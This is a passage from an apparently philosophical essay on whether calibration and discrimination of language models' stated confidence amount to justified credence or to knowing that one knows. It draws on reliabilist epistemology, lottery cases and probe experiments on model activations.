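This also explains why the question did not arise for full beliefs. If we treat a full belief as a credence of 1, a process whose beliefs are true a fraction $r$ of the time has a calibration term of $(1-r)^2$, so its calibration improves as $r$ increases. A process can be well calibrated without getting close to the truth only if it produces intermediate credences.

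### Nearby cases and broken fingers

To answer Goldman, Dunn argues that a process's actual record is not enough to show whether it is reliable. He imagines a professor who lies to every odd-numbered visitor of the day and tells the truth to every even-numbered one. Jane has always happened to be even-numbered, so everything she has learned from him is true. Her way of forming beliefs is still unreliable, because she could easily have arrived one place earlier in the line. To assess a process, we therefore also have to consider what it would produce in nearby possible cases. In these cases, the process and the world's lasting regularities, such as the professor's alternation, stay the same, but accidents such as the time of Jane's visit vary.

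If the person whose opinions are 70% true has that rate by accident, it will change as she forms new opinions and drops old ones, so her uniform credences of 0.7 are not calibrated across nearby cases. If the rate is stable, she is reliable. Dunn accepts this second conclusion. He gives the example of someone who, whenever she has a credence in a proposition, also has one in its negation. Half of these propositions must be true, so a credence of 0.5 in each would be perfectly calibrated in every possible case. He compares her to someone who sees a tiger running toward him and believes only that there either is or is not a tiger running toward him. That person is reliable despite having a serious problem.

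Whether a language model's confidence meets Dunn's standard can depend heavily on which cases count as nearby. Finlay and colleagues' larger model had a near-constant confidence of about 80%, but it got 83% of mathematics problems right and only 5% of obscure factual questions. Its confidence comes close to meeting the standard if people use it only for that kind of mathematics, but not if they might just as easily ask about obscure facts. Dunn's account gives no precise rule for choosing between these descriptions of the model's use, and he grants that it is difficult to say in general how far beyond the actual cases to look.

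Dunn then considers two processes for diagnosing broken fingers. Out of 100 patients with swollen fingers, 70 have a fracture. The first process responds only to swelling and, like predictor A, assigns every patient a credence of 0.7 in a fracture. The second also responds to pain, like predictor B. It assigns 0.9 to the half in severe pain and 0.5 to the half in little pain, which are the fracture rates in the two groups. Refinement is again 0.21 for the first process and 0.17 for the second. If all these rates are stable, both processes are perfectly calibrated, and for Dunn they are equally reliable, even though any doctor would prefer the second.

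His burglar alarm example makes the objection harder to dismiss, because the more useful process is slightly worse calibrated. One alarm responds to a sound with a credence of 0.6 that there is a burglar, and there is a burglar in 60% of those cases. Another responds to a shadow with a credence of 0.96, and there is a burglar in 95% of those cases. The second alarm's credence is off by 0.01, so it is less reliable by Dunn's measure. But anyone designing a security system would choose it, provided burglars set off both alarms about equally often.

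Dunn replies that reliability is only one of the qualities we want in a process. Doctors also want informative credences, and refinement may measure how informative credences are. He connects refinement with what Goldman called power, the capacity to produce true beliefs in answer to many of the questions someone wants answered. A process can lack power because it rarely answers or because its answers are uninformative, and poor refinement reflects the second problem. On this view, a process that always gives the credence 0.7 is reliable but has little power.

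Dunn concedes more about a doctor who could use either process and chooses the one that ignores pain. He says this doctor would plausibly be better justified in using the other process, because it takes account of all the same evidence and more. Justification would then depend on something besides reliability. He notes that full beliefs raise similar problems, as when someone overhears that it is raining while reading online that it is not.

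### Evidence that a process ignores

Tang gives a case like the careless doctor's. A weather forecaster knows that it rains on 20% of days in a city, and every day she announces a 20% chance of rain without looking at the latest data. She is calibrated. But if she has data that point strongly to rain on Wednesday, her credence of 0.2 for that day seems unjustified. Tang grants that it still has something right about it, since 0.2 is better than an arbitrary 0.1. He concludes that calibration is good for a process to have but not enough for justification, because new evidence can defeat a credence that was once justified.

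He does not return to the Brier score, because using it would mean that intermediate credences are never perfectly justified. If someone sees a silhouette that might be a horse, an intermediate credence that it is a horse may be exactly the right response. Instead, he adapts the philosopher William Alston's account of full belief, which centers on the idea of a ground. A ground is a psychological state, such as a visual experience, a memory or another belief, that serves as the input to the process that forms a belief. It includes only the features of the input that the process takes into account.

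For Tang, a credence of $x$ in a proposition is justified if it meets two conditions:

- It rests on some ground, and propositions that people believe on that ground are true about a share $x$ of the time.
- The person has no more inclusive ground for which that share is clearly different from $x$.

The shares are hypothetical frequencies, which cover many similar cases and not just the ones that have occurred. This lets the account apply to a coin that someone tosses only once.

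The second condition deals with ignored evidence. Suppose someone seems to see an elephant and becomes confident that one is in front of her, although she remembers taking a drug that causes hallucinations of elephants. Her visual experience alone would justify her confidence, but not when combined with the memory, because such experiences are usually misleading in people who have taken the drug. Tang considered requiring people to use all their relevant evidence, but "relevant" seems to mean "affecting justification", which would make the definition circular. Requiring them to use everything they remember would be too demanding.

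Zhao (2022), in *Reliability, Accessibility, and Justified Credence*, argues that this account does not properly explain degrees of justification. Tang suggests that a credence is better justified the closer it is to the relevant frequency. Zhao replies that a person's own perspective can also strengthen the justification of a credence, whereas the second condition only allows that perspective to weaken it.

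### The ground used and the grounds available

Pettigrew (2018), in *What is justified credence?*, illustrates the problem of ignored evidence with an urn of 100 numbered balls. Half are white, but I don't know which numbers they have. I draw ball 73 and see that it is white, but I attend only to the number and assign a credence of 0.5 to the ball being white. That credence fits the ground I used, since half the balls are white, but it does not fit the more inclusive ground I have, which is seeing both the number and the color.

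Tang's second condition correctly excludes this credence, but Pettigrew argues that it also excludes others that it should allow. Suppose someone tells me that a die is fair, that it landed on a number below 4, and that the number is above 1. You learn only that the die is fair and that it landed on 2 or 3. We have the same information about the result, and because the die is fair, we both have a credence of 0.5 that the number is even. All of your grounds support 0.5, but one of mine, that the number is below 4, supports a credence of one third. By Tang's conditions, your credence is justified and mine is not, although we differ only in how we received the information.

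Pettigrew concludes that there are two kinds of justification. A credence is doxastically justified if it fits the ground it actually rests on, and propositionally justified if it fits the most inclusive ground the person has. In the urn case, my credence of 0.5 is doxastically but not propositionally justified. The two credences about the die are justified in both ways.

He also argues that the accounts of Dunn and Tang coincide once we settle which process formed a credence. Settling this is known as the generality problem, a long-standing difficulty for reliabilists. Suppose Ida hears her biology teacher say that Darwin was born in 1809 and forms a credence of 0.9 that this is true. We could describe her process as trusting people, trusting teachers, or trusting this teacher about Darwin, and the share of true claims might differ for each. Whether her process is calibrated can therefore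 depend on how we describe it, just as a constant confidence of 0.7 may be calibrated over all of a model's answers but not over its answers about geography.

Pettigrew adopts a solution from Juan Comesaña, who includes the ground in the description of the process, so that the process to assess is "forming a credence of $x$ in this proposition on this ground". This process produces only the credence $x$, so it is calibrated exactly when the proposition is true in a proportion $x$ of the nearby cases where the person has that ground. This requirement is almost word for word Tang's first condition.

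The solution still requires us to know which ground a person used. Alston answers that some psychological mechanism produced the belief, and that the relevant cases are all those to which the mechanism would respond in the same way. If Ida's mechanism responds to what her teacher says about Darwin regardless of the pitch of his voice, cases in which he speaks in a higher voice also count. Tang acknowledges that this assumes there is always a definite mechanism. This is hard to check in people. With a language model, researchers can change one feature of the input or the activations and see whether the confidence changes, although the results may still fit several descriptions of the mechanism.

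### Why calibration is worth having

Pettigrew argues that even if the accounts coincide, they do not explain why anyone should want a credence that matches a frequency. A credence could match many other quantities, such as the proportion of people with the same evidence who have an opinion on the question. Calibration is also not a plausible goal in itself, because someone with a credence of 0.5 in a proposition and 0.5 in its negation is certain to be calibrated, while someone with credences of 0.99 and 0.01 is certain not to be, even if the proposition is true.

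He answers that the goal is accuracy, and that we pursue it through calibration relative to a ground. If a proposition is true in a fraction $r$ of the cases where someone has a given ground, a credence of $r$ gives her the best expected score under the Brier score or any other strictly proper scoring rule.

Pettigrew therefore returns to the kind of score that Dunn rejected, but uses it to compare only credences that rest on the same ground. This avoids the problem in the bird example. Someone who sees a red patch cannot do better than a credence of 0.7, while someone who sees a blue patch can do better than 0.6, and the first person is no longer penalized because red patches are a poorer guide. The goal of accuracy also explains why doctors want to know about pain, since a better ground improves refinement.

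Dunn gives a more practical answer. A juror may want to know whether a witness is justified in being 60% confident that the attacker had brown hair, and a measure that favored extreme credences would count against this witness just for being unsure. Ramsey's answer, as Tang reconstructs it, is that people act on their credences. Someone whose credences match the frequencies may still get wet one day after deciding not to buy an expensive umbrella, but in the long run her choices will satisfy her desires better than if she had overestimated or underestimated the chances. The rule for when a model should answer relies on the same reasoning.

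Beddor's *The Reliabilist and the Bayesian* raises a different objection, that all three accounts allow fully justified credences to violate Bayesian norms, such as the norm that credences should obey the laws of probability. Suppose a doctor has a credence of 0.7 that a finger is broken, because it is swollen, and a credence of 0.5 that it is not broken, because it is swollen but hurts only a little. With the frequencies in Dunn's example, each credence fits its own ground, but they add up to 1.2. Tang's second condition would rule out the 0.7, but it requires only an approximate fit, so it might still allow two credences that add up to 1.02.

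Beddor prefers to measure the reliability of a person's credences by their average accuracy in relevantly similar situations. If accuracy is measured by a strictly proper score, credences that violate the laws of probability can never have the highest possible average. He develops this as a condition on the credences people have before they receive any evidence, and suggests that a credence is reliable enough if it scores as high as the person can on that topic, which allows intermediate credences to be justified. But Tang had already raised a problem for a similar repair of the Brier account. Suppose someone knows that a shop's lights are on whenever it is open, and that they are off now, but cannot infer that it is closed. Her low credence that it is closed may be the best she can manage, but it still doesn't seem perfectly justified.

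### Classifiers compared with stated confidence

Suppose a language model states 0.7 confidence after every answer and is right 70% of the time wherever people use it. Suppose also that a classifier trained on the model's activations separates the model's right answers from its wrong ones. Several experiments come close to this case.

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, tested two open reasoning models. They trained a linear probe on the activations at the point where the model had finished reasoning but not yet begun its answer. The probe learned from about 10,000 answers to TriviaQA questions, which another model had marked as right or wrong. They then compared it with stated confidence on new questions, with ten answers to each. These are the results for Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA and two other sets of factual questions:

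| Questions | Accuracy | Source of confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | Stated | 0.178 | 0.825 | 0.184 |
| | | Probe | 0.015 | 0.948 | 0.081 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | Stated | 0.529 | 0.812 | 0.455 |
| | | Probe | 0.014 | 0.913 | 0.097 |
| Natural Questions | 44% | Stated | 0.436 | 0.705 | 0.416 |
| | | Probe | 0.078 | 0.826 | 0.177 |

The probe did better than the stated numbers on every measure, including on the two sets it had not trained on. Its advantage in AUROC matters most, because no order-preserving rescaling of the stated numbers could have produced it. On SimpleQA, where the model got under 7% right, the probe reduced ECE from 0.661 to 0.075, but its Brier score of 0.076 was slightly worse than the 0.062 of a constant prediction at the base rate.

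The closest match to the imagined model was Qwen3-14B on MMLU's multiple-choice questions, where it stated a confidence near 0.9 for almost every answer. Its ECE was 0.085. Its AUROC was 0.729, so the small differences between its stated confidences carried some information about which answers were correct. The activations carried more information, since the probe had an AUROC of 0.857.

Other experiments have also found probes to be better calibrated than stated confidence. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that linear probes outperformed stated confidence in three domains. On factual recall and logical reasoning, the probes' AUROC was 0.09 to 0.15 higher, and their calibration error was little more than half as large. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) tested EF-8B, a model that forecasts events. The model was right 70% of the time when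 its stated probability was 0.93, and 44% of the time when it was 0.75. Its stated probabilities had an ECE of 0.093, compared with 0.044 for a probe.

The information in the activations was mostly about the question. When Xi and colleagues compared only right and wrong answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.650 for Qwen3-14B. With 32 answers to each TriviaQA question, the answer the probe rated highest was right 77.8% of the time, hardly better than the most common answer at 77.1%, although at least one of the 32 was right for 87.9% of the questions. The probe also missed some confident errors. On MMLU questions where the model chose the same wrong answer however the options were ordered, the probe's average confidence was 0.67.

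### Whether the model has this information as a ground

Suppose the imagined model's stated 0.7 expresses a credence. By Dunn's standard, the process behind it is perfectly reliable if its 70% accuracy is stable, and the classifier shows only that a more powerful process is possible. In Pettigrew's terms, the credence is doxastically justified because it fits its meager ground, perhaps only that someone has asked a question. Whether it is propositionally justified and meets Tang's second condition depends on whether the model also has the information in its activations as a ground. If it does, the model is like the forecaster who ignores the day's data.

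A blood test may show that a patient is low on iron, but she does not have evidence of this just because her blood carries the information. The drug-taker's memory is different because she could take it into account in judging whether there is an elephant in front of her. A probe might detect information that the model could use in a similar way, or information that is merely present in the model, as the iron level is in the patient's blood.

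A probe learns from thousands of marked answers, and the model has no such answer key, which is one reason to compare the probe to a blood test. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the activations encode. But someone who sees a yellow toadstool has its color as a ground for thinking it unwholesome, even if she doesn't know how many yellow toadstools are unwholesome. For Ramsey and Tang, that frequency matters whether or not she knows it. If the activations are like her experience of yellow, the model could have a ground without knowing what it indicates.

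A better test is whether the model uses the information it has about its own accuracy. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for two directions in the activations of three open model families. One predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it stated. In the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the two was below 0.04 in every layer, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle. They conclude that the model contains the information it needs to state its confidence accurately but fails to use it when it states a number.

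They also showed that a direction associated with stated confidence affects what the model writes. Shifting Mistral 7B's activations one way along it lowered the model's average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to 23%, and shifting them the other way raised it to 99%. Their evidence that the information about accuracy has no effect is less direct. Two probes can have perpendicular weights and still give correlated predictions, because their input activations are correlated. When the models rated their confidence without solving the problem, another way of measuring the two directions gave a similarity of up to 0.26, which suggests a weak connection. When the models solved the problem and rated their confidence at the same time, the similarity fell as low as −0.63.

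*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) gives the best evidence that a model bases its stated confidence on some internal information. The researchers studied how Gemma 3 27B rates its confidence in answers to trivia questions. Signals about confidence appeared in the middle layers at the first token after the answer, before the model reached the request to state its confidence, and later layers used them to produce the rating. When the researchers replaced the activations at that token with those from a low-confidence question, the model's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer were unchanged. The signals also explained differences in stated confidence that the token probabilities did not.

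This is close to what Alston means by a ground, an internal state that the process takes into account. The state need not contain everything a probe could read. Gemma's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones only moderately well, with an AUROC of 0.71.

Information could also count as a ground because it influences other decisions. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. In the abstention experiments described earlier, Kumaran and colleagues probed the activations just before the answer for information about correctness and found little. The probe's AUROC was 0.59, against 0.62 for recalibrated token probabilities. They also found no sign that any information about correctness beyond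 stated confidence and token probabilities influenced the decision to abstain. Some models may therefore have little unused information about correctness.

Training can teach a model to state information that previously only a probe could read. Xi and colleagues replaced the confidence numbers in Qwen3-14B's own answers with the probe's scores. In one answer, the model had said with 85% confidence that York was the first British city to be a European City of Culture. The correct answer was Glasgow, and the probe's score lowered the confidence to 66%. They then trained the model on about 10,000 such answers to TriviaQA questions. On the three other sets of factual questions, the average ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.135 and its AUROC rose from 0.715 to 0.774, more than halfway to the probe's 0.81.

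After this training, the model's stated confidence is probably based on much of the same information the probe uses. The case for calling that information a ground before the training is weak unless it already affected something the model did. Tang's definition doesn't specify how easily someone must be able to use a state for it to count as a ground. The drug-taker needs only a reminder, but Qwen3-14B needed thousands of corrected examples, which is more like teaching someone to notice a feeling she had never been able to pick out.

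## Why calibration may fall short of knowing that one knows

Suppose a model answers questions about capital cities, gets 95% of them right, and states a confidence of 0.95 after every answer. Its calibration is perfect. When someone asks for the capital of Portugal, it writes "Lisbon, 95%". The following argument concludes that calibration isn't enough for the model to know that it knows this:

1. Second-order knowledge is about a particular answer, such as "Lisbon".
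2. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, and a predictor that gives every answer the same confidence can have it.
3. Such a predictor responds to a right answer exactly as it does to a wrong one.
4. No one can know that a particular answer is right, or that they know it, just from a response that is the same for right and wrong answers.
5. So calibration alone does not give second-order knowledge.

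Most of the dispute is about step 4, but critics could challenge the other premises too.

People sometimes claim to know that they know a whole subject, as in "I know my capitals". A model that is right about 95% of capitals might know this about itself. But it would still not know which capitals it knows, so it would not know whether it is right about Lisbon. Stating the right percentage also doesn't show that the model knows its accuracy. Finlay and colleagues' larger model seems to have stated about 80% whatever the question, which matched its accuracy on only one kind of problem.

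Another response is to define calibration more strictly. The constant predictor may still meet Dunn's requirement of a stable success rate. Multicalibration by subject would exclude that predictor if the model did better in some subjects than in others, but only because this standard already requires some discrimination.

The most interesting challenge is to step 3. The model's confidence never changes, but its answers do, and it presumably writes "Lisbon" because of what it learned about Portugal. If it therefore knows that Lisbon is the capital, and also knows that it answered "Lisbon", it can infer that its answer is right. The inference is good, but it has nothing to do with calibration, since a model that always stated 0.2 could make it too. It also shows only that the answer is right, not that the model knows it.

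### The inspector who never looks

Adler (2005), in *Reliabilist Justification (or Knowledge) as a Good Truth-Ratio*, gives a case that supports step 4. In a factory, exactly one widget in every thousand is defective. One inspector knows this and stamps every widget "OK" without testing it, knowing that 999 of every 1,000 stamps will be right. A second inspector tests each widget with a detector and is wrong 0.3% of the time. Adler argues that only the second inspector can know that a particular widget is fine, although the first is right more often. The first can justifiably be 99.9% confident that any given widget is fine, but he can't justifiably believe outright that it is.

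Comesaña, in *What Lottery Problem for Reliabilism?*, replies that the careful inspector is in fact more reliable where it matters. She is wrong more often overall because she rejects some good widgets. When she says "OK", she is almost always right:

| | Stamps everything | Uses the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all verdicts that are right | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| Chance that a widget marked "OK" is fine | 99.9% | 99.9997% |
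| Likelihood ratio of "OK" | 1 | 332 |

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the verdict "OK" for a good widget divided by its probability for a defective one. It shows how much the verdict should change the odds that the widget is fine:

$$\text{odds after the verdict} = \text{odds before it} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

The same formula applies to correctness predictions. Before we see the capital-city model's confidence, the odds that an answer is right are 19:1. The model always gives 0.95, whether the answer is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. Predictor B gave 0.9 to 45 of 70 right answers and 5 of 30 wrong ones. A prediction of 0.9 from B therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 3.9, which raises the odds from 7:3 to 9:1.

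Comesaña shows that reliabilists can disagree about whether the first inspector's beliefs are justified. His beliefs can be justified if a reliable process is one that makes its beliefs highly probable, but not if it must have a likelihood ratio clearly above 1, however rare the defects are. But Comesaña notes that many philosophers think a belief that a lottery ticket will lose is justified but isn't knowledge, and they could say the same about the first inspector's beliefs.

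Adler explains the difference by saying that the first inspector's method guarantees one failure in every thousand, while the second inspector might get every widget right. This explanation is hard to apply to language models. If the capital-city model had an independent 95% chance of success on each of 100 questions, it could get them all right, with a probability of about 0.6%. If it always got the same five wrong, failure would be guaranteed. It would be strange if this difference settled whether the model knew that it was right about Lisbon. A better explanation may be that the first inspector never looks at the widget.

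### Lotteries and bare statistics

Thomson (1986), in *Liability and Individualized Evidence*, gives an example with the same probability as the model's 0.95. Alfred believes that Bert will lose a lottery because Bert has only five of the 100 tickets. Bert does lose, so Alfred's belief was true, and he had good reason to think it 95% probable, but he did not know that Bert would lose. Thomson adds that Alfred still wouldn't know this in a larger lottery, however small Bert's chance of winning.

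She suggests that Alfred lacks a reason that guarantees the truth of his belief, which would keep him from being right just by luck. Alice believes that Bertha will lose another lottery because the seller tore up Bertha's ticket stub and the organizers will draw the winner from the stubs. It is much more plausible that Alice knows, because the fact she relies on causes Bertha to lose.

Thomson uses these examples to explain a puzzle about courts. Suppose Tice and Simonson, acting independently, both shoot at Summers. Tice fires 95 pellets and Simonson fires five, and a single pellet kills Summers. The probability that the pellet was Tice's is 0.95, but most people would be uneasy about convicting Tice of murder on this basis. Thomson suspects that they want evidence with a suitable causal connection to the crime. A witness's report that a cab looked red has such a connection if the cab's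 being red caused the report.

Eyewitness testimony is sometimes no more reliable than statistical evidence. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, compare two lawsuits against a bus company. In one, a witness who is right about 70% of the time says the company's bus caused the harm. In the other, the only evidence is that the company owns 70% of the local buses. Courts typically accept the first kind of evidence and reject the second. Enoch and colleagues point out that the witness's reliability is also a statistic, since about 30 of every 100 buses she identifies as the company's will belong to someone else.

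This comparison suggests a good defense of the capital-city model. Its answer "Lisbon" is like the testimony of a witness who is right 95% of the time, and someone who hears the answer may well learn the capital of Portugal from it. But the 0.95 is like the witness's record, which helps a court decide how much to trust her but would be no evidence about the bus without her testimony. The record also doesn't distinguish the times she saw the bus clearly from the times she was mistaken.

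Legal cases are imperfect evidence about knowledge, because courts may have practical reasons for rejecting statistics. Courts also commonly accept purely statistical evidence in lawsuits over harm from toxic substances, as *Causation, Statistical Evidence, and Toxic Torts* points out. Enoch and colleagues themselves argue that courts should put accuracy ahead of knowledge. They say that if you had to choose between two legal systems for your children to live under, you should choose the one that convicts fewer innocent people, even if the other requires courts to know that the accused is guilty before convicting.

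But people make the same distinction outside court. In another of Enoch and colleagues' examples, you hold a ticket with a one-in-a-million chance of winning, and you have heard nothing about the result. You don't know that you have lost. Now suppose the chance was one in a thousand, but you have read the winning numbers in a newspaper and yours aren't there. Allowing for misprints, the probability that you won is again one in a million, but this time you know that you lost. Enoch and colleagues attribute the difference to what you would have believed if you had won.

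### The reply from ordinary induction

If a high success rate can't give the model knowledge, people may seem to know very little. Smith, in *What Else Justification Could Be*, discusses two examples from other philosophers. Richard Foley thinks our evidence that a lottery ticket will lose is at least as strong as our evidence that a room we have just left still has furniture in it. John Hawthorne observes that we have only statistical grounds for thinking an apparently healthy person won't soon have a fatal heart attack. But if I know that a friend will be at work on Monday, it seems to follow that she won't die of a heart attack on Sunday.

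Smith answers with the idea of normic support. Suppose a computer picks its background color at random when it starts, with a one in a million chance of red and otherwise blue. I turn it on and leave the room without seeing the screen, so I know only the odds. Bruce, who doesn't know the odds, walks in and sees a blue screen. The screen is more likely to be blue given my evidence than given Bruce's, because people sometimes hallucinate or see things in odd lighting. But Smith argues that only Bruce is justified in believing that it is blue, because if he were wrong there would have to be an explanation, such as a hallucination, whereas if I were wrong there might be nothing to explain beyond the computer having happened to pick red.

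Smith ranks possible worlds by how normal they are. Evidence $E$ normically supports a proposition $P$ if the most normal worlds where $E$ is true and $P$ is false are less normal than the most normal worlds where both are true. He holds that evidence can justify an outright belief only if it supports the belief in this way, however probable it makes the belief. For example, if 100 fair coins are tossed, any particular sequence of heads and tails has only one chance in $2^{100}$ of coming up. Smith denies that we can justifiably believe that it won't, because it would need no more explanation than any other sequence.

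He applies the same idea to the law in *When Does Evidence Suffice for Conviction?* During a riot, 100 people each carry a television out of a shop, and only one of them has paid. Joe is one of the 100, and we know nothing else about him. We can justifiably believe that he very probably stole his television, but not that he stole it, because he could just happen to be the one who paid. If a witness had testified that Joe stole it and he turned out to be innocent, the witness's mistake would need an explanation.

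On this view, the furniture and heart attack cases differ from the lottery case. Burglars would have to work very fast to empty the room, and a healthy person's sudden death would need an explanation. Adler's related answer is that if we know someone will be in Tallahassee on Monday, our evidence already includes background reasons to expect things to go normally. When asked whether he'll have a heart attack, we are reluctant to say no only because the question draws our attention to a possibility we haven't specifically checked.

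Whether the capital-city model's belief has normic support depends on what the belief is based on. If it is based on "I am right about 95% of capitals", a mistake about Lisbon would need no special explanation, since one answer in twenty is wrong anyway. A mistake would need a special explanation if the belief is based on a memory formed from thousands of texts that name Lisbon as Portugal's capital. However, a model could have such a memory and still state 0.95 for every capital, and its calibration would then be no evidence that its confidence was based on the memory.

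Enoch and colleagues object that Smith's theory leaves unclear what makes one event call for more explanation than another. One might also prefer a belief that is almost certainly true to one that would merely be true if everything were normal. Smith accepts that some everyday beliefs may be like lottery beliefs, and says that we should then hold them only with some qualification about probability.

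Rejecting step 4 also creates a problem. If a probability of 0.95 were enough for the model to believe outright that an answer is right, it could believe this of each of its 100 answers and conclude that all 100 are right, while also expecting about five to be wrong. This is a version of Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. Kyburg denied that we can always combine justified beliefs in this way, whereas Smith denies that the lottery beliefs are justified.

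### Knowing that an answer is probably right

Thomson thinks it would be wrong for Alfred to tell Bert, "I know you are going to lose, so throw away your tickets." This would invite Bert to rely on something for which Alfred has no guarantee. But Alfred could properly say that Bert will very probably lose. A model's answer of "Lisbon, 95%" is cautious in the same way.

Moss (2018) would allow that Alfred knows something here. In *Probabilistic Knowledge*, she argues that credences can be knowledge just as full beliefs can. For example, someone's credence of 0.4 that it is raining can be knowledge. Moss calls what this person knows a probabilistic content, as distinct from a proposition, such as that it is raining. If Moss is right, and if the capital-city model has credences at all, it might know that its answer is 95% likely to be correct.

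Calibration would still not guarantee this kind of knowledge. *Probabilistic Knowledge and Cognitive Ability* argues that a credence counts as knowledge only if its accuracy comes from cognitive ability or skill. A model that states 0.95 out of habit and happens to be right 95% of the time wouldn't meet this condition, but one that had learned its success rate from experience might, even if it stated the same number every time.

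Knowing that an answer is probably right is also different from knowing that one knows it. A forecaster can presumably know that there is a 40% chance of rain on a day that stays dry. Similarly, the capital-city model might have the same probabilistic knowledge about all 100 of its answers, including the five that are wrong. It can't know that it knows those five, because no one can know something false. So its probabilistic knowledge can't distinguish the answers it knows from the ones it doesn't.

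The model could instead have a credence about its own knowledge, such as 0.9 that it knows the capital of Portugal. This credence might also count as knowledge on Moss's view. The model would then know that it probably knows the answer, which is closer to second-order knowledge, but it might still not know the answer.

### Correct answers and known answers

The usual measures of calibration and discrimination count any right answer as a success, even a lucky guess. Predicting which answers are right is therefore different from predicting which answers the model knows.

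The model in the earlier example gets 70 of 100 two-choice questions right by knowing 40 answers and guessing the rest. The table shows how three predictors would score at predicting whether the model's answer is right, and at predicting whether the model knows the answer.

| Confidence assigned | Brier score for correctness | Brier score for knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if known, 0 if guessed | 0.30 | 0 |
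| 1 if right, 0 if wrong | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 on every answer | 0.21 | 0.33 |

The first predictor perfectly identifies what the model knows. But its Brier score for correctness is worse than that of the constant 0.7, because it assigns 0 to 30 lucky guesses. The second predictor has a perfect score for correctness, but it assigns 1 to those 30 guesses, as if the model knew the answers. The constant 0.7 is calibrated for correctness, but it is 0.3 too high as a prediction of knowledge.

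P(IK) stands for the probability that "I know", but it has the same limitation. Kadavath and colleagues labeled every right answer "I know", so their method would teach this model to predict about 0.5 on questions where it only guesses. On a two-choice question, a 0.5 could mean that the model is guessing or that it has some real but weak evidence, and a reader can't tell which from the number alone.

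Asking a model the same question many times exposes random guesses, since the answers vary, but it doesn't expose every kind of luck. In an example from Roderick Chisholm, a man sees what looks like a sheep in a meadow and believes there is a sheep there. He is looking at a dog in disguise, but there happens to be a sheep behind the hill. His belief is true and seems justified, but it isn't knowledge. A model could be in a similar position if it confused Charles Darwin with Abraham Lincoln. It would give 1809 every time it was asked when Darwin was born, and it would be right, because both men were born that year.

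How much this matters depends on the test. On a multiple-choice test with four options, about a quarter of random guesses are right, so a correct answer can be poor evidence of knowledge. Lucky guesses are much rarer when a model has to produce an obscure name or an exact date.

### Whether calibration is necessary

Colin Radford's *Knowledge—By Examples* (1966) describes a French Canadian named Jean who says he knows no English history. When a friend tests him, he correctly answers that Elizabeth I died in 1603, but thinks he is guessing. He had learned the date years earlier and forgotten doing so. Radford argues that Jean knows when Elizabeth died, although he isn't sure and would deny that he knows.

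If Radford is right, a person can know an answer while having far too little confidence in it, so first-order knowledge doesn't require calibration. Some philosophers would reply that Jean doesn't know the date, because knowledge requires belief and he doesn't believe his own answer. Either way, Jean doesn't know that he knows, so the example can't show that someone could have second-order knowledge without calibration.

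Suppose a model assigns a 0.97 probability of being correct to every answer it knows and 0.1 to every answer it gets wrong. It is slightly underconfident about the first group and slightly overconfident about the second, so it isn't calibrated. But these small errors don't seem like a reason to deny that it knows what it knows. Likewise, the underconfidence that Michael and colleagues found on easier questions doesn't by itself show that the models were unaware of knowing the answers.

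The case is harder to judge if the model is more underconfident. If it assigned 0.6 instead of 0.97 to the answers it knows, its discrimination would still be perfect. Taken literally, though, 0.6 means serious doubt, and someone who seriously doubts that she knows something doesn't seem to know that she knows it. But the model might be confident internally and report its confidence poorly. One sign of this would be that it gave and defended its 0.6 answers even when a mistake would have very serious consequences. Second-order knowledge may therefore require a good deal of confidence, but the stated number doesn't have to match the success rate.

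Calibration is a property of a set of answers, which is another reason against requiring it for knowing that one knows. A model that is sure of its answers about chemistry but gets half of them wrong is badly calibrated overall. That doesn't seem to prevent it from knowing that it knows the capital of Portugal, if its confidence about capitals has a separate and better basis. Similarly, people are often overconfident about the stock market but still know that they know their own names.

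## Whether knowing that one knows requires discrimination

The capital-city model states 0.95 for right and wrong answers alike. If that is why it lacks second-order knowledge, such knowledge seems to require discrimination. But it matters which kind is meant, because philosophers who connect discrimination with knowledge usually have a single judgment in mind, whereas AUROC describes a set of answers.

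### Barns, twins and dachshunds

Goldman (1976), in *Discrimination and Perceptual Knowledge*, proposed that someone knows a proposition only if he can distinguish the situation in which it is true from relevant situations in which it is false. In his best-known example, Henry is driving through the countryside, gets a good look at a barn and says it is a barn. Ordinarily we would say he knows this. In a second version, the district is full of papier-mâché facades that look exactly like barns from the road. Henry happens to be looking at a real barn, but he would have said the same about a facade, so most people are inclined to say he doesn't know. His eyesight, evidence and confidence are the same in both versions.

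Henry could conceivably be looking at a facade even in an ordinary district, but Goldman thinks this possibility becomes relevant when there are facades nearby. He doesn't settle how near they would have to be, or whether facades in Sweden would count.

Goldman was writing about perception, but his idea extends to second-order knowledge. If Henry can know that he sees a barn only if he can tell barns from the facades around him, then a model that knows that it knows an answer should be able to tell answers it knows from the relevant ones it doesn't. When a model makes up plausible answers about obscure subjects, those answers are like the facades.

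Goldman adds that a possible mistake counts against a person's knowledge only if the situation would look the same to them in the respects that lead to their belief. In his example, Oscar sees a dachshund and believes that it is a dog. Oscar would also mistake a wolf for a dog, but he still knows that the dachshund is a dog, because a wolf would look quite different to him. This restriction would explain why a model's false confidence about chemistry needn't undermine its second-order knowledge about capitals.

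Discrimination can fail at two points. Goldman describes a perceiver as a mechanism that turns stimulation into percepts and then percepts into beliefs. The perceiver fails to tell a barn from a facade if both produce the same percept, or if they produce different percepts but the same belief. A model's activations might be the same for right and wrong answers, or they might differ without affecting its stated confidence. The probes that Xi and colleagues trained did better than stated confidence, which suggests that some differences in the activations don't affect stated confidence.

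### Judging whether to try

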